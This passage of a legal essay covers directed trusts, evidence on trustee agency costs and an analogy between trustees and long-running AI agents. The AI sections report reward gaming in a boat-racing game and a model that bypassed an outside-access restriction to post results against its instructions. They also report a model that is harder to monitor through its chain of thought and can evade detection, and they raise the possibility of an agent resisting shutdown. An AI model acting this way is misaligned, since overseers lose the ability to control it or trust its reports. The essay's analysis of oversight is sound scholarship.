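Under the original section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code, T would have had to refuse if the order was manifestly contrary to the terms or if she knew it was a serious breach of P's duty. Morley and Sitkoff report that no state that had legislated specifically on directed trusts had chosen this standard, and the Uniform Law Commission deleted it from the Code in 2018.

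Several states, including Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota, went to the other extreme and relieved the trustee of liability for following orders. Read literally, their statutes would protect T even if she signed the transfer knowing exactly what P was doing. Supporters argue that the family loses nothing if only P is liable, because S could have made P the sole trustee, leaving the family with only P to sue. The weakness in this argument is that S chose to put T in the middle of the transaction, and he may have expected her to refuse an order to help rob his family.

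The Uniform Directed Trust Act follows Delaware's middle course. T must take reasonable action to carry out P's orders and is not liable for doing so, but she must refuse if complying would be willful misconduct. She would almost certainly have to refuse to sign the transfer to P's wife if she knew the facts. If P orders a foolish purchase in good faith, she should make it, and she must do so promptly and at a reasonable price. She must also ignore orders that fall outside P's power, such as a spoken order when the terms require a written one.

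The drafters left "willful misconduct" undefined so that courts could develop its meaning. Delaware's narrow definition requires malice or an attempt to defraud or to seek an unconscionable advantage, and excludes even gross negligence and recklessness. A trustee with reasonable doubts may ask a court for instructions.

### No duty to watch each other

T can refuse only what she knows about, and under section 11 of the Act she has no duty to monitor P or to warn B1 and B2 when she would have acted differently. P has no duty to monitor T either. Utah has adopted the rule in the Utah Code's *No duty to monitor, inform, or advise* (2025). T and P must give each other information that is reasonably related to both their jobs, but neither has to look for wrongdoing.

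The drafters were partly reacting to *Rollins v. Branch Banking & Trust Company of Virginia* (2002). The trustee had no control over the investments, and the person who did had concentrated them dangerously. The judge wrote that he could not hold a trustee liable "for decisions that it did not and could not have made" (quoted in Northern Trust's *Allocating Fiduciary Responsibility*). But he did hold it liable for failing to tell the beneficiaries about the risk. The Act rejects that duty to inform. Morley and Sitkoff still regard the case as a sign that judges dislike trustees with no responsibility, and this was one of the committee's reasons for keeping the ban on willful misconduct.

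A good argument for the rule is that having T review each of P's investment decisions could easily cost more than the losses it prevented. S would pay two people to do the same work, and a nervous T might delay every order while she consulted her lawyers.

But the rule also gives T a reason not to look closely. She is probably safe if she never asks who the buyer is, but if she discovers that it is P's wife, complying may become willful misconduct. The Act helps a little, because checking once does not give her a continuing duty, but what she learns from that check can still oblige her to refuse.

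The official comments emphasize that a directed trust gives the beneficiaries more fiduciary duties in total than an ordinary trust, because the director owes a trustee's full duties and the directed trustee must also avoid willful misconduct. This is true compared with a single trustee, but it is less reassuring if the settlor could have appointed the two as joint trustees. Under section 703 of the Uniform Trust Code, each would have had to use reasonable care to prevent a serious breach by the other. A settlor who divides the job between a director and a trustee loses that mutual supervision, and may mistakenly believe he has increased it.

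S can impose monitoring duties in the terms, since the rule against them is only a default. He could require T to report any purchase by P or P's relatives to B1 and B2 before completing it, and require P to read T's annual report. T and P might charge more for this, but a few specific checks would cost much less than a duty to review everything.

S should also decide who can dismiss P. Under section 16 of the Act, a court may remove a trust director on the same grounds as a trustee, but that section does not cover a protector whose only power is to replace T. If that is P's only power, B1 and B2 may have no clear way to remove him unless S includes a clause that provides one.

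## Evidence on whether the controls work

S would find little evidence on whether families lose less money when their trusts have removal clauses, a protector and extra reporting requirements. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, reported that there was no significant quantitative research on charitable trusts. They found that such research on private trusts, apart from a handful of surveys, covered only investment law and the competition between states for trust business.

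### Why trusts are hard to study

If a company's directors give themselves more room for careless or dishonest management, investors will pay less for its shares, and researchers can measure the fall in the share price. Sitkoff (2003), in *Trust Law, Corporate Law, and Capital Market Efficiency*, points out that a family trust has no equivalent measure because its beneficiaries have no developed market in which to sell their interests. Many American trusts also contain a spendthrift clause, which stops a beneficiary from selling her interest and her creditors from seizing it.

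T sends her reports to the family, not the public, so outsiders mostly see totals, which don't show how T treated B1. A bank tells its federal regulator how much it holds in all its trust accounts combined, and the federal tax agency publishes state-level summaries of the income tax returns that trustees file.

Court records are public, but they include only the breaches that somebody discovered and sued over. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 trustees commit a breach, and that beneficiaries discover a fifth of these breaches and sue over each one, so there are 20 lawsuits. The state then requires annual reports. Breaches fall to 60, but beneficiaries now discover half of them, so there are 30 lawsuits. A researcher who counted lawsuits would conclude that trustees were behaving worse, even though the reform had reduced breaches.

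### A change in the investment rules

Researchers can at least observe how much stock bank trustees hold. In the 1990s, most states replaced the old prudent man rule with the prudent investor rule, the modern portfolio standard, and the rest had followed by 2006. Because states changed the rule in different years, researchers could compare trustees in states that had changed it with trustees in states that had not yet.

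Suppose trustees in one state raise their stockholdings from 50% to 58% of assets after the reform, while trustees in a state with the old rule go from 50% to 55%. A booming stock market could explain the increase of five percentage points common to both states, because rising prices make stocks a larger part of a portfolio. The other three points are the estimated effect of the reform.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2007), in *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, examined the years 1986 to 1997. According to their later summary, institutional trustees held about 2 to 4 percentage points more stock after the reform, mostly in place of government bonds.

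Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2017), in *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk*, extended the comparison to 2008 and asked whether trustees had managed the extra risk sensibly. They used banks' reports to the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which in an average year covered about 790,000 trust accounts worth $811 billion in 2010 dollars. The reform raised the share of trust assets held in stock by about 3.3 percentage points overall.

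The effect built up slowly. Among banks with medium-sized accounts, it was about 1.4 points in the year a state changed its law and about 6 points five or more years later. Gradual change makes sense because trustees pay tax and trading costs when they rearrange a portfolio, and the rule gives them a reasonable time to do it. The researchers also found no sign that stockholdings were already rising faster in the reforming states before the law changed, which makes it more likely that the reform caused the increase.

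The reform explains only part of the increase in trusts' stockholdings, which rose from about 50% of trust assets in 1986–1994 to about 67% in 1995–2000. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff earlier estimated that the reform accounted for at most a third of the rise over the 1990s. The rest may reflect a general trend, or trustees may have followed the new thinking about investment before their own states wrote it into law.

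### Which trusts took the extra risk?

A trust of $100,000 that supports an elderly widow cannot bear a bad year in the stock market as easily as one of $1 million. A trustee who took the new rule seriously would therefore have bought more shares for large trusts than for small ones. The FDIC figures do not cover individual accounts, so Schanzenbach and Sitkoff sorted the banks by the average size of their accounts.

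Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found no reliable change in stockholdings at the quarter of banks with the smallest average accounts, below about $164,000. Banks between that level and the top tenth increased their stockholdings by about 4 to 5 points in most estimates for the full period, and by 2.4 points when the data ended in 1997. Results were inconsistent for the top tenth, which would have included a bank whose average account matched S's $1 million. Trusts at those banks already held more stock, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff suggest that their settlors were more likely to have written exceptions to the old rule.

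This pattern is reassuring, but an average can hide bad decisions about individual trusts. A bank with an average account of $500,000 might have put a poor widow's $80,000 into shares and left a rich family's money in bonds. The bank's total would look much the same as if it had done the opposite.

The 2017 study also looked for rebalancing, which means selling shares after they have risen, or buying them after they have fallen, to restore the planned mix. Suppose T keeps S's $1 million half in shares and half in bonds. The market rises by 20% between January and June, so the shares are worth $600,000. T sells $50,000 of shares and buys bonds. If the market rises by another 20% by December, the remaining shares are worth $660,000, or 32% more than in January, although the market has gained 44%. Judged by year-end figures alone, the shares have followed the full-year market less closely than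 they would have if T had not sold any.

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found a pattern like this after the reform. In years when the market rose, the value of the average account's shares rose by about 0.77 points for each percentage point of the market's full-year gain, down from 0.96 before the reform. But the value of the shares followed the market's movement from January to September more closely than before, as expected if trustees were adjusting their portfolios later in the year. In falling markets, trustees did not seem to buy more shares, perhaps because they needed cash to pay beneficiaries. Trustees may also have diversified their shares, which the data could not show, but the researchers argue that this alone would not explain the whole pattern.

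The question became urgent after 2008, when the value of trust assets in the FDIC data fell by almost 25%. Some critics blamed the reform for encouraging trustees to buy too many shares and wanted to bring back lists of approved investments. The 2017 results count against the claim that trustees stopped managing risk. They do not show whether 67% was a better level than 50%, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff decline to judge, because experts disagree about how much risk a given trust should take.

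### Caution is easier to measure than honesty

These studies support the claim, which Sitkoff's theory needs, that trustees change their behavior when the law changes what they can be liable for. They also support the worry that liability can make trustees too timid. Banks bought more shares once the old rule was gone, so they had apparently been avoiding some because of it. In a 1986 survey that Schanzenbach and Sitkoff cite, bank trust departments reported being more constrained by fiduciary investment law than endowments, foundations and pension sponsors did.

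But Sitkoff also expects fiduciary duties to deter theft and self-dealing. We can't tell from the percentage of a portfolio held in shares whether the trustee bought some of the trust's shares herself at a low price.

Trustees may not respond to the duty of loyalty as strongly as they responded to the investment rule. If a bank holds more stock than the old rule allowed, its own report shows the breach, so *p*, the chance that somebody discovers the breach and proves it, is fairly high. If a trustee secretly buys trust property through a relative, *p* may be close to zero. The same trustee could therefore rationally obey the investment rule and break the rule against self-dealing.

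Unlike ordinary trustees, banks are also supervised by federal examiners. The examiners expect a bank to write an investment policy statement for each trust account, setting out how much risk the trust can take and the planned mix of assets. They warn in their handbook that a bank without one invites a presumption of imprudence. Some banks may therefore have responded to the reform to satisfy an examiner rather than because they feared a lawsuit by someone like B1. S's brother has no examiner as trustee, and the FDIC data exclude trusts run by relatives or lawyers.

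### The Hershey trust

Klick and Sitkoff could estimate a charitable trust's agency costs in dollars because the trust controlled a company with publicly traded shares. The trust funds the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania, which houses and teaches about 1,700 children from poor families. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, founded the school in the early twentieth century. In 2005 the trust was worth about $8.8 billion, more than half of it in Hershey Company stock. The trust owned roughly 30% of the company's shares but controlled over 75% of the votes, because the company had two classes of stock.

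On July 25, 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell their controlling interest and diversify. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale, arguing that it would lead to layoffs and plant closings. In September the trustees abandoned the sale, and the price dropped to $65.

Some of these movements could have been ordinary market fluctuations, so Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to isolate the effect of the news. In this method, the researcher usually estimates how a share normally moves with the market, uses that to predict its return on the day of the news, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return. If a share rises by 10% when the predicted rise was 1%, the abnormal return is 9%. In a competitive market, even a 1% abnormal return is considered large. Klick and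 Sitkoff found an abnormal return of over 25% when news of the sale broke, and of nearly −12% when the trustees abandoned it.

They infer agency costs from these figures because the trustees already had enough votes to choose the company's directors. If the trustees had used that power to make the company as valuable as possible, news that they might sell should have had little effect on the price of other investors' shares. The 25% jump suggests investors expected a new owner to run the company much better, or at least to pay much more than the shares were worth under the trust's control.

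Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. They put the agency costs that continued within the trust at roughly $850 million, or about 15% of the trust's value in 2002. That is close to a 30% stake's share of the total loss. The $850 million estimate does not include the cost of leaving the school dependent on one company.

The larger figure is harder to interpret than the smaller one. If the price rose because investors expected a reckless buyer to pay too much, the failed sale cost the trust and Hershey's other shareholders a gain but spared the buyer's shareholders a similar loss. Society would then have lost less than Hershey's shareholders did. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the trustees gave up money whatever the reason for the jump, and that seems right for the trust.

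The study also concerns only one company and one failed sale. Klick and Sitkoff ran several additional checks to confirm that a jump of this size was unlikely to be chance, but the Hershey trust is still unusual, because few charities control a famous company that employs much of a town. The result is good evidence that agency costs in a charitable trust can be very large, but poor evidence of how large they usually are.

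### What Milton Hershey wanted

A share price measures only money, but Hershey built the factory and the town together and may also have cared about keeping the company under local control. If he cared enough, selling would have betrayed him, and the $850 million was the cost of following his wishes. Tritt's environmentalist, who accepted lower returns for her cause, is a smaller example of the same problem.

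Klick and Sitkoff calculated that $850 million came to about $67,000 for each resident of Hershey, or $62,000 for each of the company's workers. A founder might conceivably have valued the town that much, but we cannot learn from an event study whether he did.

The known facts about Hershey give this objection only limited support. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* reports that he himself considered selling the company more than once and always meant his wealth to go first to the orphans at his school. Philanthropy Roundtable is scathing about the attorney general's conduct, but it accepts that a trust board member could reasonably have favored or opposed the sale. On this evidence, the trustees' plan was probably compatible with Hershey's wishes, though he might have objected to the particular buyer or price.

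It is also unclear how much the children lost. On the 2005 figures, the trust held about $5.2 million for each child at the school. Another $850 million would have helped needy children only if the trustees had enrolled more of them or spent more on those already there. Klick and Sitkoff themselves criticize the mismatch between the large fund and the small school. If the trustees were slow to spend the money they had, the greater agency cost may have come from how they used the fund rather than how they invested it.

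### When the supervisor has his own interests

The trustees wanted to diversify, but the attorney general, who was supposed to protect the charity, stopped them. Klick and Sitkoff, like Manne, worry that political interests may guide an attorney general. Supervising charities usually brings him little political reward, so we would expect him to neglect it most of the time. In Hershey, however, thousands of voters had a strong interest in where the company's jobs went, while the school's future pupils had no vote and did not yet know they would be affected.

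The size of an attorney general's staff is a poor measure of how well the office protects charities. A state with one part-time lawyer for all its charities will miss a great deal, but a state that hired twenty more could still assign them to the cases that matter most to voters. To judge how well an office supervises charities, a researcher would need to know which complaints it received, which it pursued, and whether the charities' intended recipients were better off afterwards.

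The Hershey case weakens the assumption that any intervention by a monitor reduces agency costs. If the attorney general had overlooked the sale, the trust would probably have ended up richer and better diversified. But the case cannot establish whether neglect or political interference does more harm across the country.

### Claims that remain untested

The evidence so far does not bear on Sitkoff's suggestion about settlor standing. Charitable trusts offer the best chance to test it, because the Uniform Trust Code lets their settlors sue and states adopted the Code at different times. By 2006, eighteen states and the District of Columbia had enacted that provision or a variant of it. A researcher could compare states before and after adoption, as Schanzenbach and Sitkoff did with the investment rule. However, the effect would be hard to measure. Ignored instructions have no annual figure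 comparable to the percentage of assets in stock, and a count of lawsuits would rise simply because more people could sue.

The same difficulty affects the duty of loyalty. The most direct test would be to audit a random sample of trusts before and after a change in the law, whether or not any beneficiary had complained. The audits would reveal breaches nobody had discovered, but families would have to open their accounts to strangers, and trustees hiding serious breaches would be the least willing to take part.

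Fees might provide a partial test of the rules on removing trustees. If easier removal forces banks to compete for existing trusts, fees should fall in states that make removal easier. The federal tax summaries that Schanzenbach and Sitkoff used include the fees trustees deducted, for 1997 and for 2000 to 2011. But those summaries sort trusts by the trustee's address, and the trust may be governed by another state's law. A fall in fees could also mean that trustees were doing less work.

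Another untested claim is that people would put less money in trust if beneficiaries could end trusts more easily. Indirect evidence suggests that settlors, or at least their lawyers, pay attention to trust law. In an earlier study, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found that reported trust assets rose substantially in states that permitted perpetual trusts and did not tax the income of trusts from other states. But some of that money may have moved from other states, so the finding shows that settlors will move a trust to get the rules they prefer, but not that they would put less in trust if those rules were unavailable everywhere.

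The public data have also become less useful, because the FDIC stopped reporting personal trusts' holdings by type of asset after 2008. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reported the same two findings about stockholdings and rebalancing again in *Risk Management and the Prudent Investor Rule*, but nobody can extend their measure of stockholdings from the same source. Much wealth was never in those figures. At the end of 2015, South Dakota alone had 32 private family trust companies, with combined assets of $61 billion.

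## How far an AI agent on old instructions resembles a trustee

The economic definition of an agent does not require a human, so an AI agent can fit it without being an agent in law. Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, only people, organizations with legal capacity and government bodies can be agents. Kolt cites Sitkoff's 2004 article in a footnote on agency costs but bases his own argument on agency law. Matching the parties to a family trust with the people around an AI agent is therefore an inference from Sitkoff's theory.

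### Who takes whose place

Suppose the director of a small charity writes instructions for an AI agent that runs its winter heating fund. The agent reads applications and pays grants of $500 to households "in real need", from a budget of $100,000 a year. The director is the instruction author, the person or body that wrote the instructions the agent acts on. She corresponds to S, the agent to T, and the households to the beneficiaries. But the households are more like the poor families a charitable trust helps than like B1 and B2, because no household has a right to a particular share.

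The company that developed the underlying model shaped how the agent behaves, and may replace the model with a newer one while the director's instructions stay the same. S's trust has no exact counterpart to this company. The nearest is a bank trustee that gives S's account to a new manager.

Comparing an AI agent to a trustee is useful when the agent serves people who did not write its instructions and cannot change them. But the person who writes the instructions is often the person served. Somebody who asks an agent to book her own holiday will notice if it books the wrong week, so trust law has little to offer her.

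It can also be unclear whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and got past a restriction on outside access to do so. T is less likely to make this mistake, because she knows that a stranger cannot amend the terms of S's trust.

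### An author who answers, one who doesn't, and one who is gone

The director is an ordinary principal while she reads the agent's weekly summary and answers its questions. If an applicant has a decent income but large medical bills, the agent can ask her whether that counts as real need. Kolt explains that under existing agency law, an agent is expected to interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask what she meant.

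Now suppose she takes on other work and stops reading the summaries. She can still rewrite the instructions or switch the agent off, as S could cancel his trust while it was revocable, but unlike S she is no longer watching. She is more like the mother with dementia whose son holds a power of attorney, except that she might start reading again tomorrow. Her silence could mean that she is satisfied or that she has not opened the message. If the agent treats silence as consent, its authority grows as she pays less attention.

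Finally, suppose she dies, and nobody else at the charity knows what she meant by "real need". The agent has her text and perhaps a record of her past decisions, much as T has S's trust document and whatever T can infer about S. Trust law becomes relevant once the person who wrote the instructions stops following what the agent does, and more relevant once she dies.

An organization complicates this, because the charity outlives its director. Her successor can quickly rewrite the instructions, whereas B1 and B2 could not rewrite S's terms even if they both wanted to. If he understands the fund and pays attention to it, the charity has a present principal again and the problem largely disappears. The harder case is a successor who has the password and could correct the agent, but doesn't know it needs correcting because he has never read the instructions.

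The old instructions also probably should not bind him the way S's terms bind T. A business should presumably be free to change what a former manager told its software to do. If donors gave to the heating fund because of its stated rules, they have a better claim that the rules should survive, for the same reasons as the donors in *Smithers*.

Human agents usually know when to stop. The son's authority under the power of attorney ended when his mother died. Kolt quotes another rule, that authority ends when the agent should conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the agent's acting for her. A program that runs every morning will keep paying grants after the director dies unless somebody has arranged to stop it. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned about using a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started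 it". He was worried about machines that act too fast for people to intervene, but a slow machine that nobody checks poses much the same problem.

### Instructions that run out

The director's instructions resemble S's terms most closely in that both are incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare contracts with reward functions, the scoring rules developers use to train some AI systems. They argue that a reward function will routinely leave out things people care about, for many of the same reasons that S's terms did. They add that nobody yet knows how to express some goals in a form a system can learn.

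Designers may also leave a gap in a rule on purpose because they expect to know more later. They can plan to revise the rule themselves or rely on a third party to fill the gap when a dispute arises. If the designers disappear, they can no longer revise the rule, but a third party can still fill the gap, as American courts do when they revise a dead settlor's terms.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Somebody later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase. She knows that law and custom add unwritten terms to her contract, and that she may have to pay for the damage or lose future work. Fiduciary duties similarly fill the gaps in a settlor's instructions to a trustee.

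Telling the robot never to break anything would be wrong if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that designers can build in a fixed list of a community's values. They want AI systems to be able to work out what the surrounding norms require in a particular case. That ability would matter more to the absent director than to one who could answer a question about the vase.

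Changed circumstances make the gaps worse. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. They also consider an agent that goes shopping just after an outbreak of bird flu, when it is unclear whether its user would rather pay more or go without. A user who sees the receipt can change the instruction that evening. But if fuel prices double after the director's death, the heating agent may go on paying $500 to households that can no longer buy enough fuel with it, whereas Pulitzer's trustees knew that they could ask a court.

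### What long-running agents have done

AI agents do not yet run for nearly as long as a trust lasts. OpenAI describes models that may act over hours, days or even weeks. But instructions can be much older than any single run. If the charity restarts its agent every morning with the same text, an agent that has been running for only an hour may be following ten-year-old instructions.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the length of a run itself causes problems. Its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and the company found that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer. This resembles the temporal agency problem, but the cause was poor memory, whereas T would more likely drift because B1 kept asking her for money.

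The new model also often kept trying when it met an obstacle, sometimes in ways its users had not authorized, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, retrained it, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can still lead to an unacceptable outcome.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. OpenAI was describing its own model, and it did not report how often the failures occurred. Its account is good evidence that agents can depart from their instructions during long tasks, but we cannot use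 it to estimate how likely the heating agent is to do so.

The safeguards also depend on somebody being there to respond. When the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. If the heating fund's alerts go to the dead director's inbox, a pause in January will leave every household waiting for a decision that nobody will make. Letting the agent continue would avoid the delay but leave the suspected error in place.

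Even an attentive supervisor cannot always undo a mistake. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorized submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used its method in their own entries. The heating fund would have similar trouble recovering $500 from a household that had spent it on fuel.

### Agency costs without selfishness

T may neglect the portfolio because the work is tiring, or buy its shares cheaply for herself because she likes money. The heating agent does not get tired and has no bank account of its own. This might suggest that it creates no agency costs, and that a theory designed for selfish trustees does not apply to it.

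Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI agent's goal may differ from its designer's even though she chose it, because the goal she specified may not be the one she had in mind. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic", because the agent and the designer each do what serves their own objective, even if that reduces value for the other.

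Jensen and Meckling's definition of residual loss supports the same reply, because it covers any difference between the agent's decisions and the best ones, whatever the cause. Let *V* measure how well a decision serves the author's purposes. If *a* is the decision that serves them best and *b* is the one the agent makes, the loss is

*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*).

Suppose the director told the agent to close applications as quickly as possible. The households in the worst trouble often send incomplete papers. If the agent wrote back for the missing pages, 180 of the year's 200 grants might go to households the director would have chosen. If it rejected incomplete applications to save time, perhaps only 120 would. That would send another 60 grants, worth $30,000, to people she would have ranked lower. A clerk who followed her priorities but stole 5% of the budget would have cost the fund $5,000. These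 figures are invented, and the misdirected grants still do some good, but an honest agent pursuing the wrong target can do more damage than a dishonest clerk.

Blaming the agent for a badly written instruction may seem unfair. A trustee who faithfully follows outdated terms is not disloyal either, and the law treats the problem as a reason to change the terms. Kolt instead emphasizes that AI agents often lack competence for unfamiliar tasks. If the director's instructions were perfect and the agent misread half the applications, the remedies would be closer to the duty of prudence. The objection to blaming the agent is therefore partly right, because although agency costs can arise without selfishness, its absence changes which rules are useful.

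The rules against disloyalty still have a purpose because companies have interests, even if their software does not. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds the same item for $425 and $450 and buys it at the higher price because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The heating agent could similarly recommend a fuel supplier that pays its developer. Kolt adds that evidence of self-interested behavior by AI agents themselves is limited but growing, so the problem may not lie only with the companies.

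Selling the house to the estate agent would have aligned his incentives with his client's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the equivalent for a robot as giving it the true human utility function, a complete account of what people value. That is also impractical, since the director could not write such an account even for her own heating fund.

### An agent with nothing to lose

If T breaks her duty, a court can make her pay. In Riedl and Desai's example, a human agent with authority to spend $100 on a courier spends $150. She owes the $50 if the extra spending was beyond her authority. An AI agent that makes the same mistake has no money to pay with and no career to damage. The extra sanction that would deter T from self-dealing therefore has no direct effect on the heating agent.

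A developer could perhaps build an agent that cared about its own money. But Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who replies that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve. An agent that valued its own freedom might also resist being shut down.

Liability can still influence the people and companies responsible for the agent. Kolt expects it to make developers and users more careful, but several of them may share responsibility for one error, and a court has to decide who should pay. Twenty years after the director wrote her instructions, the developer may also have closed and the employee who installed the agent may have retired. B2 faced a similar risk in a silent trust.

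Removal suits AI agents better than surcharge does. When a court removes a bad trustee, it deters others and prevents her from doing more harm. Switching off an AI agent prevents further harm even if the threat of being switched off never affected its behavior. Removing the agent, like removing T, can be justified by weaker evidence than a surcharge would need. But Kolt points out that stopping an agent can cause harm when people depend on it, and the heating fund's applicants would need somebody else to read their forms.

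### Full records and unreliable reasons

An AI agent's actions can be easier to observe than T's. Kolt notes that developers can design an agent to record its activities automatically and in detail. The heating fund could have a list of every document the agent opened, every message it sent and every payment it made, a fuller record than most families get from a trustee.

Such a record would make some breaches easy to find. If the agent sent money to an account that belonged to no applicant, comparing its payments with the list of applicants' accounts would show it. It is harder to judge whether the agent assessed a household's need properly because, as in *Matter of Hyde*, that depends largely on how it reached the decision. An AI agent may also write out its reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought, but Kolt warns that this account may not accurately reflect how the agent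 operates.

Recent evidence gives more reason for caution. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

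Astra does not necessarily behave worse than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior. OpenAI also says that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection. But the lower number of flags is less reassuring because monitoring also became harder. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

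Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly. They feared that competitors would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard.

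The heating fund's payment record is better evidence than the agent's explanations, which have the same weakness as T's careful notes about B1's requests. But Kolt notes that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with people. T can't decide the same request twice without remembering the first time. If the agent's stated reason for refusing a family is their income, somebody could resubmit the same application with only the surname changed.

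Even a complete log is useful for monitoring only if someone reads it. The log might run to thousands of pages a year, and the absent director will not read any of them.

### When copies make the same mistake

Trustees differ in training and temperament, so their mistakes vary. People can copy a trained AI system as often as they like, a major difference between human and machine agents that Kolt draws from work by Anthony Aguirre and colleagues.

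Suppose 1,000 charities each use an agent to run a fund, and a new welfare benefit changes what counts as income. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the change, about ten charities will make mistakes. If all 1,000 agents are copies of one model with similar instructions, there may be a 1% chance that nearly all of them get it wrong. The average number of charities making mistakes is about ten in both cases, but only the copies create a serious risk that poor households will be refused by nearly every charity at once. The copies' mistakes would not be perfectly correlated, because they read different applications, but they would probably be more correlated than those of 1,000 human clerks.

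Shared errors are also harder to notice. If T's portfolio does much worse than similar trusts, B1 has some reason to suspect her. If every heating fund refuses the same kind of household, comparing the funds won't reveal the error. But one attentive charity that discovers it can warn all the others, and the developer may be able to correct every copy, whereas a court that surcharges one careless trustee does not make other trustees more competent.

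### Proposals that assume a principal

Much of the legal work on AI agents assumes that the user is present. Riedl and Desai ask what changes when software replaces the human agent and "the principal remains the same". They rely on a definition of agency in which the principal has control, and want designers to add loyalty and disclosure to the usual aims of making AI helpful, honest and harmless. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask whether an online platform should be able to stop users from letting AI agents operate their accounts. They propose that the user must be able to withdraw the agent's authority at any time, which protects an attentive user but is of little use to one who has died.

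Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI should meet the standards of a fiduciary such as a doctor or lawyer. It would act in the user's best interest, protect her privacy and disclose conflicts of interest, such as payments from payday lenders to a platform that advises on business loans. Erickson accepts that the duty might legally fall on the companies instead of the software. The user resembles B1 more than S because she depends on the agent now. An applicant to the heating fund could benefit from such a duty after the director's death, but the duty would not settle which of two needy households the agent should help when the budget covers only one.

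Kolt comes closer to addressing the principal's absence. Besides the rule that authority can end when circumstances change, he cites one that lets an agent appoint a subagent in an emergency, when it is "not feasible" to contact the principal and the agent must act to protect the principal's interests. But this rule deals with a temporary absence, after which a human agent can explain what she did and the principal, unlike the dead director, can approve it or object.

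Kolt also notes that AI agents may have to serve many people whose interests conflict, and mentions a trustee's duty of impartiality as one precedent. He asks but does not settle whether some agents should advance an abstract purpose instead of any person's interests. The trustee of a charitable trust already does this, and the heating fund is a similar case once its director is gone.

Another approach depends less on the principal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that advanced AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. The heating agent could keep obeying the law after the director's death, provided it learned of changes in the law. This duty resembles the mandatory core of trust law, which S could not remove.

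But laws written for people may not cover everything an agent can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI, and that legal concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to software. Most of the heating agent's possible mistakes would also be legal. For example, it could give every grant to the households that fill in forms best.

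Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed papers, including Kolt's article and those by O'Keefe and colleagues and by Riedl and Desai. The concerns they found in earlier research included the difficulty of determining who an agent's principal is and the lack of consistent human oversight. The heating fund has both problems after the director's death, because the charity must decide who now has authority over her instructions and who will check that the agent follows them.

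## Applying the trust's controls to AI agents

Suppose a retired bookkeeper sets up an AI agent in 2026 to award small scholarships. She gives $400,000 to a charity with a volunteer board, and each year the agent chooses twenty students to receive $1,000 each from the charity's account. Ignoring interest and costs, the money will last until 2046. She instructs the agent to help students on the local college's evening bookkeeping certificate "who might otherwise have to give it up". She reads its reports and answers its questions until she dies in 2029. By 2034 the college has replaced the certificate with a full-time accounting diploma, and most applicants are school-leavers rather than the working adults she had in mind.

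She could have appointed a human trustee, but a fee of 1% of the assets would start at $4,000 a year, a fifth of what the fund gives away. Controls on the agent have to cost much less than that. Few rules deal specifically with AI agents. Raji and Bashir found only one formal governance framework devoted to them, which Singapore released in January 2026. Each control proposed here for the scholarship agent is therefore an inference from trust law. Erickson and several Australian bodies have recommended related measures, but for AI that advises its users or for the companies that develop it.

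### Permitted actions and a standard of conduct

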